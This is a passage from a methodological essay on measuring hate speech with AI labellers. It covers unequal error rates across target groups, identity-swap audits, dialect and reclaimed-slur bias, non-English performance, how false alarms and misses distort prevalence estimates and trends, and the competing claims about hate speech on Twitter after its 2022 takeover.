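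A comparison between groups can depend on the design even when the researcher keeps it fixed. For example, if batching makes a model label insults to Muslims as hate speech more often and insults to women less often, the measured difference between the two groups will depend on the batch size.

Other people need enough detail to repeat the work. Besides the model version and the date, Rothschild and colleagues ask for the prompts, any instructions that apply to the whole session, the temperature and other settings, and the number of runs. They also ask whether earlier exchanges could influence later answers, and whether anyone had trained the model further for the task. Reiter and colleagues add the arrangement of the questions, the batch size and any request for confidence. If the provider of a moderation endpoint doesn't disclose some of this, as is often the case, the researcher should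 state what is unknown and why.

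## Checking whether a model treats all target groups alike

Researchers often use hate-speech labels to compare groups, for example to see whether women or Muslims receive more abuse on a platform. Such a comparison requires measurement invariance, meaning that the labeller applies the same standard to every group. A high score against human labels doesn't guarantee this, and many researchers don't check. Vergani (2026), in *Can AI reliably detect online hate?*, summarises a review of 56 studies from 2017 to 2025, of which only 35.7% fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias.

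### How unequal miss rates create a false difference

Suppose 10,000 posts mention women, another 10,000 mention Muslims, and 500 in each set are hateful. A model never flags a post that isn't hateful, but it misses more of the hate against women.

| | Posts about women | Posts about Muslims |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 500 | 500 |
| Miss rate | 30% | 10% |
| Posts the model flags | 350 | 450 |
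| Apparent prevalence | 3.5% | 4.5% |

A researcher who counts flags would report 29% more hate against Muslims than against women, although both groups receive the same amount. This error is hard to detect from the model's accuracy, because the model labels 99% of the 20,000 posts correctly. Unequal miss rates can also hide a real difference. If 643 of the posts about women were hateful, the model would flag about 450 posts in each set, and the two groups would seem to receive equal amounts of hate.

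Labelling more posts would not remove the false difference between groups, because the model's miss rate for each group would not change. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains that labelling errors correlated with a variable in the analysis bias the result, however small the average error is.

The statistician William Meredith defined measurement invariance formally in 1993. In the notation of *Position* (2025), a critique of giving AI models psychological tests designed for humans, the condition is:

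F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

For hate speech, X is the label, ξ is how hateful the post really is, and g is the group it concerns. F is the probability distribution of the labels. The condition holds if two equally hateful posts are equally likely to be flagged, whichever groups they concern.

### One sentence, seven groups

An identity-swap test directly checks whether a model treats all target groups alike. A researcher takes one sentence, changes only the name of the group, and compares the model's labels. Fasching and Lelkes used such swaps, but without human labels.

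Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a public test set with human-checked labels. To find out where detection fails, they reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 organisations that deal with online hate. They then wrote 29 functional tests, each checking one ability with a set of short sentences. Eighteen tests contain hateful sentences, such as threats, slurs and insults with disguised spelling. The other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants" (the counterpart of "I hate immigrants") and sentences that quote hate speech to condemn it.

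Five trained people labelled every sentence. The researchers dropped any sentence on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label, along with every other sentence from the same template. That left 3,728 sentences, 69% of them hateful. The set includes sentences from 421 templates, 325 hateful and 96 harmless, that appear once for each of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

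Röttger and colleagues tested a version of BERT trained on Davidson and colleagues' 2017 tweets. It labelled only 35% of the sentences about women correctly, compared with 69% to 74% for the other groups. The workers who labelled those tweets had tended to label sexist terms offensive rather than hateful, which probably explains much of the gap. Google's Perspective API was about 80% accurate for every group.

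Some sentences are harder than others, so a fair comparison looks at each template separately. The excess error of group *g* is its error rate minus the average error rate of the other groups on the same templates:

Δ(g) = average over all templates t of [ e(t,g) − average of e(t,h) over the other six groups h ]

The error e is 1 if the model gets the sentence wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Take the hateful template "I really can't stand [group] like you." Its contribution depends on which versions the model misses:

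| Versions the model misses | Excess for women | Excess for Muslims |
|---|---|---|
| Women only | 1 − 0/6 = 1 | 0 − 1/6 = −0.17 |
| Women and immigrants | 1 − 1/6 = 0.83 | 0 − 2/6 = −0.33 |
| All seven groups | 1 − 6/6 = 0 | 1 − 6/6 = 0 |

In the last row, the model fails completely but equally for every group, so no group has an excess. The measure therefore has to accompany the ordinary error rates.

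### Current models and hate against women

In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) applied this formula to four models from Chinese developers in September 2026. Their prompt asked for a label, a confidence score and a brief reason, but didn't define hate speech. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of harmless sentences that a model leaves unflagged. All four models scored above 0.95, which most researchers would consider good enough.

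| Model | Balanced accuracy | Excess miss rate for women, in points (95% interval) | Excess miss rate for immigrants, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) | 0.8 (−0.6 to 2.3) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) | −0.2 (−1.0 to 0.7) |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) | 2.9 (1.0 to 5.1) |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) | −0.2 (−0.4 to 0.0) |

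Hy4's miss rate was 8.3 points higher for women than for the average other group, which amounts to about 27 more missed sentences out of 325 hateful templates. DeepSeek missed about 14 more. DeepSeek had the highest balanced accuracy and MiniMax the lowest, so a researcher who chose by that score would have picked a worse model for comparing women with other groups.

Many of the missed sentences were blunt. For instance, Hy4 missed "Women are just so sickening" but flagged the same sentence about other groups. Nine of its 32 misses were sentences with disguised spelling, and when it got the normal version of a sentence wrong, it tended to get the disguised version wrong too. Wang and Song calculated their intervals as if the templates were independent, so the intervals are probably too narrow, but Hy4's gap is large enough that it is still unlikely to be due to chance.

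Another possible objection is that swapping the group changes more than the name. People say "women like you" to one person they dislike, whereas "trans people like you" sounds more like an attack on a group. This may explain some of the misses, but not the one on "Women are just so sickening", which is about women in general.

Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition, which lists sex among the protected characteristics, to the prompt. Hy4's excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points, DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6 and GLM's from 1.6 to 1.5. Wang and Song conclude that the definition left the gap unchanged, but the 95% interval for DeepSeek's change runs from a fall of 4.1 points to a rise of 0.5, so the definition may have done nothing or removed most of that model's gap. It clearly did not close the gap for Hy4.

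Some of the remaining misses also follow the definition quite closely, because it covers abuse of a group's members only if they are attacked for belonging to the group. DeepSeek did not flag a threat to murder "that woman" because nothing in the sentence showed that her sex was the motive. That reading is defensible, but DeepSeek flagged the same threat against a member of each of the other six groups. Swapping the target group shows that the model was inconsistent, but a person still has to decide which label is right.

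GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But eight of its 13 false alarms about Black people were sentences with reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. On the templates that all seven groups share, GLM's excess false-alarm rate for Black people was 3.6 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Most other differences in false alarms also shrank towards zero. With only 96 harmless templates, though, the test could easily miss a difference of two or three points.

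### Whether stated reasons explain the errors

Wang and Song also compared the reasons a model gave for different versions of a sentence. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as "personal dislike toward a specific individual", but described the version about trans people as aversion to "transgender individuals as a group". The researchers searched for such contrasts with a list of key phrases and found them in 22 of the 30 templates that Hy4 missed for women but got right for other groups. The equivalent figures were 9 of 16 for DeepSeek and 4 of 6 for GLM.

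They conclude that these models apply a different concept of hate speech when the target is women. The labels alone show that the standard is unequal, but the reasons the models gave are weaker evidence of the cause. The prompt listed the label before the reason, so a model that followed this order had already written "non-hateful" when it began to justify that label. Calling the hostility personal is one of the few justifications that would fit, so the reasons would differ somewhat between target groups whatever had caused the labels to differ.

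Other experiments suggest caution about the reasons models give. Chance and Chang gave models a definition of reclaimed slurs that mentioned identity, pride and camaraderie, and the models then used words from it even when explaining why a slur was derogatory. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) found that models' labels depended on a text's dialect or the name in it, but that their justifications rarely mentioned this influence. Wang and Song themselves treat the reasons as a model's stated criteria and don't assume that they describe its internal process.

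Changing the prompt provides better evidence of whether a model's stated reason is the real one. HateCheck's definition lists national and ethnic origin but not immigration status. After Wang and Song added this definition to the prompt, Hy4's excess miss rate for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The model missed 13 sentences that it had flagged before, and its stated reason was that immigrants weren't on the list. Since both the labels and the reasons changed to match the definition, the stated reason is probably the real one. This also suggests a simple remedy, naming immigrants in the definition.

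Replacing "women like you" with "all women" would test the explanation for women in the same way. If Hy4 then flagged the sentences, it had probably treated the originals as attacks on one person. If it still missed them, the reason it gave was wrong.

### Reclaimed slurs

Comparing groups on shared templates misses false alarms that still affect people who use reclaimed slurs. Chance and Chang's November 2026 audit examined these words directly. Of its 300 English posts, 100 contained an anti-Black slur, 100 a homophobic slur and 100 a slur against women.

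The researchers tested four general models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildChat) and four moderation systems (OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard), with the Perspective API as a baseline. All are from 2024 or earlier. Agreement with the community's majority label, measured by kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. It was highest for the slur against women and lowest for the anti-Black slur, where nearly every system did worse than chance. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so always answering "reclaimed" would have been about 59% accurate. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's endpoint exceeded that accuracy, and only with definitions in the prompt.

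These low figures are partly due to the reference labels. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected the labels for *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* from 21 people recruited through networks such as Black in AI and Queer in AI. On a measure similar to kappa, agreement among the labellers was 0.06 for the anti-Black slur, 0.15 for the homophobic one and 0.21 for the one against women. If those figures also apply to whether a use is reclaimed, a rough estimate from a standard formula in test theory is that the votes of two separate panels of six people would have a correlation of only about 0.28 for the anti-Black slur and 0.61 for the slur against women.

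The systems did worst on the anti-Black slur, which was also the slur on which people agreed least. Chance and Chang interpret this result as a sign that the systems serve Black users worst. That may be true, but noisy labels could also explain some of it, because no system can agree closely with labels that another panel would often reverse. Noise can't explain everything, though, since WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. Its developers built it for a different task, screening requests to chatbots.

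Whether a system was built for moderation made little difference to the results. The form of its written policy mattered more, because it determined whether the researchers could try to correct the system. ShieldGemma's policy is part of its prompt and explicitly prohibits racial slurs. When Chance and Chang added an exception for reclaimed slurs, the model's F1 score for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The average violation probability it assigned fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the exception could let more real attacks through.

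In this audit, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard offered no comparable way to add an exception. Llama Guard flagged many friendly uses, even though its policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people, which shouldn't cover them. Including definitions in the prompt improved the results of GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but worsened those of Llama 3.1 and WildChat.

A platform that wants to permit reclaimed slurs also needs to know something about the author. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues asked people whether a post should be reported. The Perspective API's scores were generally closer to the answers people gave when they assumed the author was outside the targeted group, except for the slur against women. A prompt can tell a model to assume that the author belongs to the group, but the model would then miss attacks by outsiders who use the same words.

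### The author's dialect

A model can also apply different standards to posts depending on who wrote them. Much of the early research on this concerned African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. According to the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that models trained on common datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect "offensive". Human labellers were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its probable dialect, so part of the bias came from the human labels.

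In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five collections of tweets. They applied them to tweets by users whose vocabulary was typical of either Black or white neighbourhoods in the United States. The classifier trained on the 2017 tweets labelled 4.9% of the first group's tweets hateful and 1.9% of the second's. But among tweets that contained the same variant of an anti-Black slur, it labelled 57.8% of the first group's hateful and 64.5% of the second's. Some of the overall gap therefore came from how often each group used particular words. The tweets had no human labels, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the gap was error.

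Törnberg avoided this problem by writing 20 short messages that expressed frustration or confrontation, each in standard American English and in African American English with the same content. Nineteen models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether the messages were toxic and whether they were angry. Eighteen of them called the African American English versions toxic more often, and the average gap over all 19 was 9.1 percentage points. All 19 called those versions angry more often, by an average of 15.3 points.

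Chance variation in the models' answers is unlikely to explain near-unanimity among models from nine companies, but the models were all tested on the same 20 messages. Törnberg produced the dialect versions by applying a list of grammatical features to standard sentences, so they may differ from what people write. The models were also asked about toxicity, not hate speech. The experiment is a good reason to test for a dialect gap in hate-speech labels, but it doesn't show how large that gap is.

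Work on emotion labels has found similar results. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found that the better models wrongly labelled texts as expressing anger or disgust more often when the texts were in African American English. GPT-4o-mini and a related model missed joy in such texts 3.5 to 4 times as often as in general American English. Preference training, which uses reward models to score a language model's answers, may be one source of these differences. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models' accuracy in matching human preferences was 4% lower on average for African American English.

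A researcher who compares a model with human labels on 200 posts is unlikely to notice a dialect gap of nine points. Detecting a gap of that size reliably would take more than 400 posts in each dialect if a third to a half of the posts are toxic. A test with matched texts requires far fewer because the content is the same in both dialects. If the human labellers share the model's bias, their labels will closely agree with the model's, and even a large sample won't reveal the bias.

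### Languages other than English

*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) adapts HateCheck to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, and combines the result with an earlier test set for Malay, Mandarin, Tamil and Singlish, the English-based everyday language of Singapore. Local experts chose the target groups and native speakers checked the sentences. The next table gives the best and worst F1 scores (from 0 to 100) for six of the models tested without further training.

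| Model | Best result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 89.0 (Indonesian) | 80.2 (Thai) |
| Gemini | 84.6 (Indonesian) | 74.8 (Mandarin) |
| Gemma | 83.1 (Vietnamese) | 74.5 (Singlish) |
| DeepSeek | 77.3 (Vietnamese) | 66.0 (Tagalog) |
| Qwen | 77.2 (Vietnamese) | 58.3 (Tamil) |
| SeaLLM | 74.3 (Vietnamese) | 54.9 (Tamil) |

The hardest language differed from model to model. o3 scored 86.0 on Tamil, the language on which Qwen did worst. Further training on social media posts raised Gemma's score from 76.6 to 82.3 for Thai but lowered it from 77.0 to 65.0 for Mandarin. A researcher who compares hate speech across languages therefore has to measure the chosen model's errors in each language, and measure them again after any further training.

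Without that training, the models were weakest on replies that quote hate speech to condemn it and on sentences that negate a hateful statement. Ng and colleagues didn't write tests for reclaimed slurs or for posts that mix two languages, which are common in Southeast Asia. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, also leaves out reclaimed slurs.

### From templates to real posts

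A poor result on a template test is evidence of a problem, but a model that does well may still treat groups differently on a platform. HateCheck's sentences average about nine words and have no surrounding conversation. Röttger and colleagues left out humour because people disagree about when it is hateful. The test set has also been public since 2020, so newer models may have seen its sentences in training.

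The shared templates attack every group with the same words, but real users attack different groups in different ways. Suppose attacks on women are mostly open insults and attacks on Muslims are mostly coded phrases. A model could apply the same standard to both groups and still miss more of the hate against Muslims, because coded phrases are harder to recognise. It would pass the identity-swap test, but a count of its flags would be as misleading as in the first example.

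In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared results on templates and real posts. They had three people label each of 240,000 tweets, drawn at random from a single day in September 2022 and covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. They tested classifiers and small language models from 2024 or earlier. Average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds, was 87.2% on the HateCheck templates and 9.4% on the random tweets.

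Much of that drop occurs because a program that ranked posts at random would have an average precision equal to the share of hateful posts, which is roughly 70% in HateCheck and was 0.7% in the tweets. But the models also made errors that few template tests would reveal. Among the 50 tweets that the best model for each language or country rated most hateful, 32% on average were offensive but not hateful. The targets also differed from those in HateCheck, which has no political groups and only one religious group, Muslims. Political groups received up to 66% of the hate in German tweets, and religious groups 41% in Indian ones.

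The template test therefore needs a second sample, made up of real posts about each group in the comparison. People should label these posts without seeing the model's answers. At a prevalence of 0.7%, researchers would need about 14,000 random posts to find 100 hateful ones, so they will usually have to add posts they suspect are hateful, as in a comparison of candidate models.

Even with 100 hateful posts per group, the comparison is imprecise. If a model finds about 80% of them, the difference between two groups' miss rates has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. With 400 per group, the margin is still between five and six points. The identity-swap test can detect smaller gaps because it compares the same sentence across groups.

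Auditors can also swap the groups in existing posts. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) used a language model to replace the group terms in Dutch posts. This produced 15,175 variants when the model chose the replacements freely and 21,562 when it had to use a fixed list. Such variants are closer to what people write than templates are, but a swap can change the meaning. "Go back to the kitchen" is a familiar insult to women and makes little sense as an attack on Muslims. People therefore have to check whether each variant is still natural and equally hateful.

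Researchers who compare groups should publish each group's miss rate and false alarm rate, with margins of error, next to its number of flags. If a model flags 10% more posts about Muslims than about women, and the miss rates are uncertain by 11 points, the labels don't show which group receives more hate.

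## Calculating prevalence: how labelling errors inflate or deflate it

The simplest estimate of prevalence is the share of posts that a model flags. That share includes harmless posts flagged by mistake and leaves out hateful posts the model missed. Whether the estimate is too high or too low depends on the model's error rates and on how common hate speech is, so the same model can produce an overestimate on one platform and an underestimate on another.

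### The measured share and the break-even point

Let π be the true prevalence, M the miss rate and F the false alarm rate. The model flags a share 1 − M of the hateful posts (its recall) and a share F of all the others:

measured prevalence = π × (1 − M) + (1 − π) × F

For the earlier example with 1,000 posts, this gives 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.04, or 7.8%. Subtracting the true prevalence leaves the error:

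error = (1 − π) × F − π × M

The first term is the false alarms and the second the misses, both as a share of all posts. The estimate is correct when the two are equal, which happens at one particular prevalence, the break-even point:

π* = F / (F + M)

In the example, the break-even point is 0.04 / 0.24, or about 17%. The model's estimate is too high when the true prevalence is below that point and too low when it is above, because false alarms outnumber misses only when harmless posts are common enough. The error equals (F + M) × (π* − π), so it grows in proportion to the distance between the true prevalence, π, and the break-even point, π*.

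On a platform with no hate speech, the model's estimate of prevalence would still be F, its false alarm rate. If a model is better than chance, its estimate can't be lower than this rate, so a model with a 4% false alarm rate will always give an estimate of at least 4%.

### A correct total from a poor labeller

Kotte's published error rates for three small models show how misleading a correct total can be. The test set had 500 tweets, 215 of them hateful. The counts in this table follow from these rates.

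| Model | Hateful tweets missed | Harmless tweets flagged | Break-even point | Measured prevalence (true: 43.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 68 | 68 | 43% | 43.0% |
| Mistral | 11 | 172 | 92% | 75.2% |
| Qwen | 14 | 152 | 89% | 70.6% |

Zephyr's estimate is exactly right, although it mislabelled 136 of the 500 tweets. Its break-even point happens to be 43%, the same as the share of hateful tweets in this set. Kotte calls this accidental cancellation. With the same error rates, Zephyr's estimate would be 33% for a set that is 20% hateful and 55% for one that is 70% hateful.

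The errors also don't cancel out within parts of the set. Suppose half of the tweets were about one topic and half about another, with 20% of the first half and 66% of the second hateful. Zephyr would label about 33% of the first half and 53% of the second as hateful. The overall figure would still be 43%, but the difference between the topics would shrink from 46 percentage points to 20.

Better labels can make a prevalence estimate worse. When Kotte prompted Zephyr to reason briefly before answering, its miss rate fell from 31.6% to 20.2%, and its false alarm rate, inferred from the published figures, fell slightly to about 22%. But the estimate worsened, rising from 43.0% to 47.0%, because the misses no longer offset the false alarms. Comparing only the estimates would therefore have favoured the prompt that produced less accurate labels.

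If precision and recall come from the same posts, dividing recall by precision gives the ratio of flagged posts to hateful ones. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) tested two models on posts it had coded by hand for antisemitism. Claude Haiku had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.85, and GPT-4o-mini had 0.79 and 0.75. Both ratios are about 0.95, so both models would undercount by only about 5%, although GPT-4o-mini made nearly twice as many errors.

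### When hate speech is rare

Few real collections are 43% hateful. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful, on average across eight languages. If the models' error rates stayed the same at that prevalence, Zephyr's labels would give an estimate of about 24%, more than 80 times the true figure. Qwen's would give 53% and Mistral's 60%. In every 10,000 tweets, Zephyr would flag 20 of the 29 hateful ones and nearly 2,400 that were not hateful.

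Error rates can differ between collections, so these figures are not predictions. The harmless posts in a test set are often heated arguments about the same subjects as the hateful ones, whereas a random stream includes many greetings, jokes and football scores, which even a strict model will rarely flag. The miss rate can also rise or fall. But if Zephyr's miss rate stayed the same, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 23.9% to 0.09% for the estimate to be correct at a true prevalence of 0.29%.

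A much better model has the same problem. With 90% recall and a false alarm rate of 1%, as in the next table, the break-even point is about 9%.

| True prevalence | Measured prevalence | Measured divided by true | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29% | 1.26% | 4.3 | 21% |
| 0.7% | 1.62% | 2.3 | 39% |
| 1.7% | 2.51% | 1.5 | 61% |
| 5% | 5.45% | 1.1 | 83% |
| 43% | 39.3% | 0.9 | 99% |

In 10,000 posts with a true prevalence of 0.29%, the model finds 26 of the 29 hateful posts and wrongly flags 100 of the 9,971 others. Its precision is therefore 21% in the first row, while the same model reaches 99% in the last. Statisticians call this the base-rate effect. Because of it, a precision figure is of little use without the share of hateful posts in the test set.

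If the true prevalence is 0.29%, this model would need a false alarm rate below about 0.06%, or one in 1,700 harmless posts, for its estimate to come within a tenth of the true figure. An ordinary test can't confirm a rate that low. If a model flags none of 1,000 randomly chosen harmless posts, its false alarm rate could plausibly be 0.3%, which alone would roughly double the measured prevalence.

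A model can underestimate the prevalence of hate speech even when hate speech is rare. A very cautious model that finds 40% of hateful posts and wrongly flags one harmless post in 10,000 has a break-even point of 0.02%, above which its estimates are too low. At a true prevalence of 0.29%, it would report 0.13%, less than half the true figure.

### Why keyword-based test sets mislead

Many researchers, including Davidson and colleagues, build test sets by searching for slurs and other words on a list, so the share of hateful posts depends largely on the list. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Rahman, Murthy and colleagues, 2021) compares four earlier sets collected by keyword, in which 6% to 31% of the tweets were hateful. A model's precision on such a set will be far higher than on random tweets.

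The error rates also change. Rahman and colleagues started from a large random sample of tweets, scored it with several classifiers trained on older datasets, and had people label about 5,000 tweets that at least one classifier rated as likely to be hateful. They then trained a version of BERT on most of these labelled tweets and tested it on the rest. The false alarm rates below are derived from their published results.

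| | Tweets with a listed word | Tweets without one |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 54.6% | 26.7% |
| False alarm rate | 17.0% | 3.8% |

BERT found a larger share of the hate speech in tweets that contained a listed word, but it also flagged more of the harmless ones. A keyword-based test would therefore have overstated both its recall and its false alarm rate. The recall figure for tweets without a listed word is very rough, because the test contained only 15 hateful tweets of that kind, of which BERT found four. The labels were also noisy, with an agreement of 0.16 on a measure similar to kappa. The difference in false alarms is better supported because it is based on 812 harmless tweets.

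Even the second column isn't representative of Twitter, because the set contains only tweets that the classifiers had flagged as suspicious. On random tweets without listed words, the false alarm rate would probably be lower still.

A test set can also mislead if researchers select its posts by the model's own labels. For *A Home for Hate*, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used GPT-4o to label 1,147,914 posts on X, formerly Twitter, from 2024 and early 2025. All the posts contained keywords related to Jewish people or the Holocaust. The model labelled 679,584 of them (59%) antisemitic. That percentage applies only to posts that matched the keywords.

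The researchers then checked 5,000 labels by hand, and their results suggest that the model counted too few antisemitic posts. The raw error rates suggest a slight overcount, since the model wrongly called a post antisemitic in 4.96% of cases and missed antisemitism in 3.76%. But the researchers had drawn about 700 posts for each of the model's seven labels (six kinds of antisemitism and "other"), so posts labelled "other" made up 14% of the check but 41% of the collection. People judged about 26% of the posts labelled "other" to be antisemitic, and about 6% of the flagged posts not to be. Applying those rates to the whole collection gives about 764,000 antisemitic posts, 12% more than the model counted. This estimate is rough because it treats all six kinds of antisemitism alike.

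### Random tweets and the problem of offensive posts

Tonneau and colleagues built HateDay, the set of random tweets from September 2022, to avoid these selection effects. The models' average precision was 87.2% on the HateCheck templates, 40% on the earlier research datasets they also used, and 9.4% on HateDay.

Even after this fall, the models did better than chance. In English, where 0.4% of the tweets were hateful, the Perspective API's average precision was 10.1%, about 25 times what a random ranking would achieve. But that isn't enough for a usable count. None of the best models had precision and recall both above 50% at any threshold, in any language or country. The models are from 2024 or earlier, and the only two prompted language models had 8 billion parameters each, so current ones may do considerably better. The estimates for single countries are also uncertain, because the samples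 contained as few as 31 hateful tweets (in Kenya).

Offensive posts were a major source of false alarms. Like hate speech, they contain swear words and insults, and they are much more common. For every hateful tweet, Tonneau and colleagues found 2.5 offensive ones in French and 19 in Portuguese. If a model wrongly flagged 5% of the offensive tweets in each language as hateful, it would add one false alarm for every eight hateful tweets in French and nearly one for every hateful tweet in Portuguese.

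The false alarm rate is thus an average over different kinds of harmless posts. If a share s of the non-hateful posts is offensive, then

F = s × (false alarm rate on offensive posts) + (1 − s) × (false alarm rate on other harmless posts)

A model's false alarm rate can rise because users start to swear more, even if the model labels each kind of post exactly as before.

Tonneau and colleagues also looked at inoffensive tweets that the best models gave high hate scores. Many quoted or mentioned someone else's hate speech. Others were replies that might have been hateful, but nobody could tell without seeing the tweet they answered. Among the hateful tweets with low scores, attacks on political groups were overrepresented in ten of the twelve samples and attacks based on gender in seven. The miss rate is therefore also an average that depends on whom people are attacking.

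### When errors cancel in a trend

Researchers often care less about the exact level of hate speech than about whether it is rising. If a model's error rates are the same on both dates, the floor of false alarms is the same too, and subtracting one figure from the other largely removes it:

change in measured prevalence = (1 − M − F) × change in true prevalence

The estimated change is then in the right direction but too small. With 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate, it is 89% of the true change in percentage points.

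Percentage changes can be much further off. If hate speech doubles from 0.29% to 0.58% of posts, the same model's estimate rises from 1.26% to 1.52%, an increase of only about a fifth, because most of the posts it flags are false alarms and their number hardly changes. Estimates of percentage change are reliable only if false alarms are negligible. If a model found half of all hateful posts and never flagged a harmless one, its estimate would be half the true figure both before and after the increase, and would therefore double too.

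The comparison is valid only if the error rates stay the same. If a researcher switches to a model with the same recall but half the false alarm rate, 0.5%, the measured figure falls from 1.26% to 0.76%, even though true prevalence is still 0.29%. A reader who didn't know about the switch would conclude that hate speech had fallen by 40%.

A change in what people talk about can have the same effect even if the model stays the same. After a racist attack, many users quote the attacker's words to condemn them, and a model that mistakes these quotations for hate speech will overestimate the rise. During an election, hate speech may shift towards political groups. If the model misses more of this kind than of other kinds, its estimate may stay flat while hate speech increases.

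A change in the amount of offensive language can create a false trend in estimates of hate speech. Suppose that 0.5% of posts are hateful in both January and June, and that a model detects 80% of them. It also wrongly flags 10% of posts that are offensive but not hateful, and 0.2% of posts that are neither.

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Offensive posts | 5% | 10% |
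| Measured prevalence of hate speech | 1.09% | 1.58% |
| Precision | 37% | 25% |

The measured prevalence rises by 45% although the amount of hate speech is the same. If people read a random sample of each month's flagged posts, they will find that precision, the share that is hateful, is lower in June because the additional flags are false alarms. Steady precision would not prove that a trend is real, though, because recall could have changed, and flagged posts do not show how many hateful posts the model missed.

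Comparisons between platforms, countries or languages need the same checks, because their users discuss different topics and swear to different degrees.

### The dispute over hate speech on Twitter

Elon Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022, and within weeks he and the Center for Countering Digital Hate had made opposite claims about hate speech on the platform. On 23 November, Musk tweeted that hate speech impressions, the number of times users saw hateful tweets, were a third below their level before a recent spike. In December, the Center's *The Musk Bump* (2022) reported that tweets containing each of four slurs had become more common since the takeover, with increases ranging from 33% for a misogynist slur to 202% for a racist one.

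In *Antisemitism on Twitter Before and After Elon Musk’s Acquisition* (March 2023), Miller, Weir and colleagues also reported a sharp rise. They combined more than twenty machine-learning models to detect antisemitic tweets in English, and the weekly average number of tweets they detected rose by 106%, from 6,204 to 12,762.

The same week, Twitter published an analysis by the software company Sprinklr. According to The Hindu, Sprinklr searched all public English tweets from January and February for 300 slurs, found about 550,000 tweets with at least one, and used an AI model to assess them. Twitter argued that most uses of slurs are not hate speech and that the number of views matters more than the number of tweets. By Sprinklr's count, hateful tweets received 67% fewer views than non-toxic tweets with slurs.

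BestMediaInfo's *More than 99% of content users and advertisers see on our platform* (2023) reported that in July, Twitter put hate speech at 0.012% of daily views of English tweets from January to May, and Sprinklr at 0.003%. PinkNews' *Twitter claims hate speech is 30 per cent lower since Elon Musk* (2023) reported that Twitter also claimed hate speech was 30% lower than before Elon Musk's takeover, and that researchers disputed this.

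The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted every mention of a slur, including reclaimed uses and tweets that condemned the word, so its figures overstate the number of hateful tweets containing those slurs. Sprinklr removed many of these false positives, but it started from a list of slurs, so it missed hate speech without them. It also used a narrower definition than Twitter did, which may help explain why its figure was only a quarter of Twitter's.

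Sprinklr's figure is also less than a hundredth of the one in HateDay, in which people labelled 0.4% of English tweets hateful. The word list probably missed a large share of the hate speech. The two figures measure different things at different times, and hateful tweets may attract few views, but for both figures to capture all the hate speech, the average hateful tweet would need to have received less than a hundredth of the views of an average tweet.

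The 67% figure doesn't support the claim of a decline. It compares two kinds of tweets in the same two months, so the gap could have been just as large before the takeover.

*X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025) later tested whether the rise in slurs was only a rise in harmless mentions. The researchers searched for tweets containing slurs in short random intervals from January 2022 to June 2023, then used Perspective to remove those with low toxicity scores. In samples of 100 tweets, 44 were clearly harmful before this filter and 91 after it. The number of remaining tweets still rose by about 50% after the takeover, from an estimated 2,179 to 3,246 a week, while the number of ordinary English tweets rose by 8%.

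Both studies reported results for three of the slurs:

| Type of slur | All mentions, per day (Center for Countering Digital Hate) | Filtered tweets, per week (Hickey and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Racist | 1,282 to 3,876 (+202%) | 579 to 822 (+42%) |
| Homophobic | 2,506 to 3,964 (+58%) | 1,310 to 1,737 (+30%) |
| Transphobic | 3,159 to 5,117 (+62%) | 115 to 418 (+260%) |

The two studies agree that hate speech grew but not on which kind grew most. This is partly because the first study covered about a month after the takeover and the second more than seven months. In April 2023, during that longer period, a beer advertisement with a transgender woman set off a wave of transphobic tweets. Hickey and colleagues left out the worst week for each type of slur, but such a controversy can last longer.

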